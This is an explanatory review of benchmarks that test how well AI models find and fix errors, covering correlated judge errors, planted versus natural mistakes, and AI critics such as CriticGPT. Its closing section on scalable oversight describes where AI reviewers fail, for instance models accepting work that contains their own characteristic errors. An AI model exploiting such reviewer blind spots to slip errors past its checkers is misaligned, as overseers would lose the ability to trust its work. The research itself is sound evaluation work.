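In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open-weight models was only 0.07.

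That low correlation makes a fixed set built from a weaker model's errors less useful for testing leading models. The open-weight judges averaged 66% and the leading ones 89%. At a correlation of 0.07, a leading model would pass roughly 86% of the items that an open-weight model failed, and the set would omit more than half of the leading model's own mistakes. A builder who wants a fixed set for the best models should therefore screen with a leading model from the same period and plan to replace the set.

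Different models' errors do not always overlap heavily. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. In 132 of the 150 passages with a major error, only one model made such an error, and in no passage did all four. However, the count covers only translations flagged as outliers, and that selection could easily miss mistakes common to every model.

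Wrong answer keys can make models' errors seem to overlap when they don't. When a key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer count as sharing a mistake. Suppose two models judge between two options and err independently on 5% of correctly keyed items, and 3% of the keys are wrong. Each will score about 92%, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.33. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226, but they tested the open-weight judges, which make so many real errors that the false ones have little effect. Some of the growing similarity among capable models may therefore come from wrong answer keys, in which case a large set of shared errors would consist partly of questions with wrong keys.

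A tester with two models can avoid choosing a single design by running both models on every question that at least one of them fails, which is 240 questions in the example. The tester can then report results separately for the 60 questions both models fail, the 140 only one fails, and the 40 only the other fails, and see that the remedy works equally well on both models within each group.

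## Tests of finding and fixing mistakes in a model's own work

A failure screen works only if a mistake shows up in the final answer, and in a long piece of work it often doesn't. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which PaLM 2, a Google model, sorts the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Its fourth step leaves out "hypochlorite", but its fifth lists all four words correctly. A test that checked only the answer would miss this mistake, so a test of error-finding needs someone to read the work and mark the first mistake.

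### Why the location matters

Tyen and colleagues collected 2,186 such solutions in a benchmark called BIG-Bench Mistake. Some have right answers despite a mistake in the reasoning, and others have wrong answers but no marked mistake. Of the 300 logical deduction solutions, 45 have right answers, but annotators marked a mistake in 294, so at least 39 of the right answers came from solutions with a faulty step. Of the 300 multistep arithmetic solutions, 255 have wrong answers, but annotators marked a mistake in only 238, so at least 17 solutions with wrong answers have no marked mistake. The annotators may have missed something in these, or the answer may have differed from the key only in form.

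Annotators mark only the first mistake because later steps are hard to judge. *ProcessBench* gives the example of a solution that finds *x* = 2 when *x* should be 3. The algebra after that may follow every rule and still not lead to the correct answer, so careful people could disagree about whether to call it wrong.

These tests also include sound solutions, so a reviewer that objects to everything will not do well. *ProcessBench* combines the two kinds in one score:

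F1 = 2*ec* / (*e* + *c*)

Here *e* is the share of faulty solutions in which the model correctly identifies the wrong step, and *c* is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. A model that accepts every solution has *e* = 0 and scores zero. A model that identifies the wrong step in 50% of the faulty solutions and accepts 90% of the sound ones scores 64%.

A marked location also lets a tester separate finding a mistake from fixing it. Tyen and colleagues had PaLM 2 rewrite the first faulty step and continue from there. This corrected 18 to 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5 to 22% when they chose the step at random. The random choice serves as a plain retry, so the difference is what the model gained from knowing the location. (Rewriting also broke up to 11% of the right answers.)

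### Who labels natural errors, and how well they agree

BIG-Bench Mistake has reliable labels because its tasks are simple. Tyen and colleagues chose five tasks that PaLM 2 did badly on and that people can check without expertise, such as sorting words or tracking objects as they change hands. At least three annotators read each solution in four of the tasks, and a program labelled most of the fifth, which involves closing brackets in the right order. The annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.979 and 0.998 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But Tyen and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are artificial.

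*ProcessBench* uses harder material: solutions by twelve open-source models to problems from four mathematics datasets. Annotators with doctoral-level training looked for the first faulty step in each solution. They hesitated when they didn't know how to solve a problem, so the builders gave them reference solutions. Three annotators checked each solution. If they disagreed, the builders brought in one or two more, and discarded the solution if no three gave the same answer. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, so they must have had nearly 4,900 annotated to get 3,400.

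| Source of problems | Right-answer solutions with a faulty step | First three annotators agree: faulty solutions | First three annotators agree: sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

These agreement figures cover only the solutions that the builders kept, so agreement across all the solutions the annotators saw was lower. Agreement was lowest on faulty solutions to the hardest problems, which are the most important ones for testing a strong model. *ProcessBench* acknowledges that the discarded solutions may well include the hardest cases.

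ReaLMistake is a compromise between these two. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, looked for tasks that are hard for models but that people can check with high-school mathematics and Wikipedia. In the first task, a model writes a mathematics problem that meets a list of requirements and then solves it. In the second, it compares each part of a claim with evidence. In the third, it decides whether a factual mistake makes a question unanswerable. GPT-4 made errors in about 62% of its responses and Llama 2 70B in about 80%.

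Fourteen faculty members and graduate students labelled 900 of these responses, at about six minutes each. One annotator judged each response and another verified the judgement. The annotators recorded whether the response contained an error and explained why, but didn't mark the step where the error occurred. On a sample of 210 responses, people caught 82 to 100% of the errors, depending on the task and on which model had written the response. Kamoi and colleagues had to remove only 3.8% of cases as subjective or otherwise unsuitable, compared with 30% for *ProcessBench*.

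### Scores then and now

Most models did poorly when these benchmarks came out. GPT-4 had the best overall score on BIG-Bench Mistake, 52.9%. On two of the three ReaLMistake tasks, it noticed only 7% and 12% of its own errors. On ProcessBench, GPT-4o scored 61.9%, but o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9%. All these models are now at least two years old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

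von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran BIG-Bench Mistake again with reasoning models. The table sets their results for OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, beside GPT-4's. The middle column has GPT-4's best score from any of the three prompts that Tyen and colleagues tried. All figures are percentages.

| Task | GPT-4, whole solution at once | GPT-4, best prompt | o3 |
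|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 44.3 | 64.3 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 90.7 | 92.0 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 67.7 | 82.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 44.0 | 91.0 |
| Closing brackets | 17.1 | 44.3 | 88.7 |

von Recum and colleagues compare o3 with the first column, which makes some of its gains look larger than they are. On shuffled objects, GPT-4 had already reached 90.7% when it reasoned about each step separately, and reasoning models do something like that by default. On arithmetic and brackets, though, no prompt got GPT-4 above 45%, so the improvement there is substantial.

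With o3 at 92%, only 24 of the 300 shuffled-object solutions are left as failures. Word sorting still has over 100, before any verification.

### Errors from older models

Every solution in BIG-Bench Mistake comes from PaLM 2, so o3's scores show how well it reviews the work of a much weaker model. A current model's mistakes may be harder to find. ReaLMistake allows a rough check of this, because GPT-4 and the weaker Llama 2 both did the same three tasks. Each cell below gives the percentage of faulty responses that the reviewer caught, with GPT-4's responses before the slash and Llama 2's after it.

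| Task | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-4 (January 2024) | Claude 3 Opus | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a mathematics problem | 48 / 81 | 60 / 87 | 36 / 73 | 82 / 97 |
| Checking a claim | 7 / 26 | 12 / 55 | 39 / 33 | 96 / 100 |
| Judging answerability | 12 / 45 | 13 / 62 | 26 / 13 | 86 / 100 |

Both versions of GPT-4 caught far more of Llama 2's errors than of GPT-4's. Models may have trouble detecting the kinds of mistakes they make themselves. The results for Claude 3 Opus, which wrote neither set of responses, fit this explanation, because it did better on Llama 2's errors in only one of the three tasks. But people did better on Llama 2's errors in all three, so those errors may just be easier to find, although people judged only 35 responses for each combination of task and model.

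Weaker models may also make several mistakes at once. In the task of writing mathematics problems, 25.0% of GPT-4's responses had faulty reasoning, 57.1% broke an instruction and 62.1% had at least one of these faults. So 20.0% had both, or about a third of the faulty responses. By the same calculation, almost half of Llama 2's faulty responses had both. A reviewer needs to notice only one fault to flag a response, so responses with two are easier to catch.

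Errors from older models are probably easier to find, so a model's error-finding score on old outputs likely overstates how well it would review current work. Testing on new outputs would fix this, but annotators would have to repeat the labeling.

### How builders plant errors

Planted errors, like counterfactual edits, don't run out as models improve. But obvious errors make useless tests, so builders need a way to keep them difficult. In OpenAI's study of CriticGPT, a model trained to review code, McAleese and colleagues gave the contractors who inserted bugs access to a critic. The critic had to miss each bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule. If a critic catches a bug with probability *q* on each attempt, the bug qualifies with probability 1 − *q*³. A bug that the critic catches half the time qualifies in 88% of cases, and one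 it catches 90% of the time still qualifies in 27%. The rule is mild, but McAleese and colleagues report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

A planted error can also leave traces that give it away. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models had trouble, but larger ones did steadily better.

Tsui's Self-Correction Bench uses three sets of mistakes. The first has trivial errors, such as an answer that is off by one. For the second, GPT-4.1 inserted errors into solutions to grade-school math problems, and another model checked that each error led to a wrong answer. The third has errors that models made in their own solutions. Such an error is natural for the model that made it, but planted when it appears in another model's response.

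The benchmark's main score compares the share of right answers with the mistake in the model's own response (*P*ₒ) and in the user's message (*P*ᵤ):

blind spot = 1 − *P*ₒ / *P*ᵤ

A model that recovers from 80% of the mistakes in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own response has a blind spot of 65%, because the second rate is 65% lower than the first. The average for 14 open-source models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so these models could often fix the error but didn't start to on their own.

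Tsui attributes this to training data. A typical example in ordinary instruction datasets contains no correction words such as "Wait" or "However", while datasets written by reasoning models contain many. Von Recum and colleagues altered the reasoning of nine reasoning models partway through, for instance by adding a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, and found that the models usually recovered. Larger models recovered more reliably, and early changes did more harm than later ones. However, the test used only problems that all nine models had solved correctly, so a model that noticed something wrong could solve the problem again. It may be unable to do this on problems where it makes the mistake itself.

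*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) is a more recent test with planted errors. Models do medical physics calculations, such as how long to run a radiotherapy machine for a given dose, and check a colleague's worksheet for the same kind of calculation. Programs write the worksheets. Half are correct, and half contain one planted error, either an arithmetic slip or a mistake that a physicist might make. Later steps carry the error forward, as they would on a real worksheet. The model has to say whether the worksheet is right, name the first wrong step and give the correct result.

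Five of the 12 models caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on at most 4% of the correct calculations, whether they saw the worksheet or only the result. But most of the errors were large, with 85% changing the result by 5% or more. A simple program that did no calculation and only flagged unusual results caught 37% of the errors and raised false alarms on 5% of the correct calculations. Nusrat is the sole author, and no medical physicists have reviewed the items yet.

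### Do planted errors stand in for natural ones?

The best evidence comes from a follow-up test in MedPhysBench. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance from its source, and some of the calculations need a correction for this. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the correction in 19 of 20 such calculations. For the follow-up, Nusrat planted the same omission in 20 worksheets and gave them to six models.

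| Model | Planted errors caught in the main worksheet test | Worksheets with the omission that the model accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99% | 17 of 20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 90% | 16 of 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83% | 18 of 20 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught 99% of planted errors overall but accepted 85% of the worksheets containing the mistake it makes itself. When shown only the results, it accepted all 20 wrong ones and rejected 19 of the 20 correct ones, proposing the value without the correction each time. Anyone who relied on the main test would badly overestimate the model's ability to check its own work.

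A shared misconception cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Luna made the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations but accepted 16 worksheets that lacked it. Omitting the step changes the result by only 3.0 to 6.5% and leaves no wrong number in the worksheet to notice, so some of the difference from the main test must come from how subtle the error is. Nusrat also chose this test after seeing the main results, and it covers only one kind of calculation.

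In Self-Correction Bench, Tsui showed models their own natural errors as if a user had made them, and the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of these errors. They may not have known how to fix the rest. So although adding "Wait" removes most of the blind spot for planted errors, it may not remove most of a model's real mistakes.

In the CriticGPT study, people preferred model-written reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs, but only 63% of the time for natural bugs. These figures measure preference between whole reviews, not how many bugs each reviewer found. Human reviewers also tend to spot natural bugs more easily than planted ones, which helps them in the natural-bug comparison. The difference between the two figures therefore cannot show whether planted bugs are easier or harder for models to find.

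An answer with an inserted flaw may still be the better one. Land and Bikel, whose item-response audit flagged suspicious answer keys, found this problem in RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models (models that score other models' responses). Some of its items pair a short response with a detailed one that contains an injected error, and the key always lists the short one as better. The detailed response can be more useful despite its error, in which case a reward model that correctly scores it higher is marked wrong.

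Builders can avoid this by requiring that the error change the final result, as Nusrat does in MedPhysBench and Tsui does for the inserted mathematics errors. That rule makes the labels less likely to be wrong, but it leaves out mistakes that do not affect the answer. On the hardest problems in *ProcessBench*, about half of the solutions with right answers contain such a mistake.

### Items for testing reviewers

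Researchers also want to know whether people or weaker models can review the work of more capable systems, a problem known as scalable oversight. Tests of this need errors that the reviewer could easily miss but that someone can still show are errors. Whoever labels the errors therefore needs something the reviewer lacks, such as a reference solution or a program that computes the answer.

In the CriticGPT study, the contractors who inserted a bug into the code had an advantage over reviewers, who had to find it. McAleese and colleagues had other contractors review the altered code without seeing the description of the bug. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors then rated whether each review mentioned the known bug. The raters saw the bug's description but not who or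 what had written each review, and none of them rated their own.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. Screening for bugs that a critic sometimes missed put the models at a disadvantage, so it cannot explain their lead. McAleese and colleagues attribute the humans' lower catch rate mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that did not exist.

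False reports matter more outside the test, where far fewer pieces of work contain an error. If a share *q* of the work is wrong, and a reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors and raises false alarms on a share *f* of the correct work, then

share of alarms that are real = *qd* / [*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*]

When Claude Sonnet 5.5 was given only the results in MedPhysBench, it flagged 99% of the errors and 11% of the correct calculations. Half of the items in that test are wrong, so about 90% of the calculations it flagged were errors. If only 1% of the items were wrong, the same rates would mean that about 8% of the flagged calculations were errors.

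Planting bugs works for testing reviewers because inserting a subtle mistake is easier than finding one. But contractors can insert only mistakes they understand, and a more capable system may make mistakes they don't. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless. If people can confirm such errors once a critic has pointed them out, benchmark builders could use them as test items that occurred naturally and that reviewers are known to miss. The set would still leave out every error that the critic also missed.
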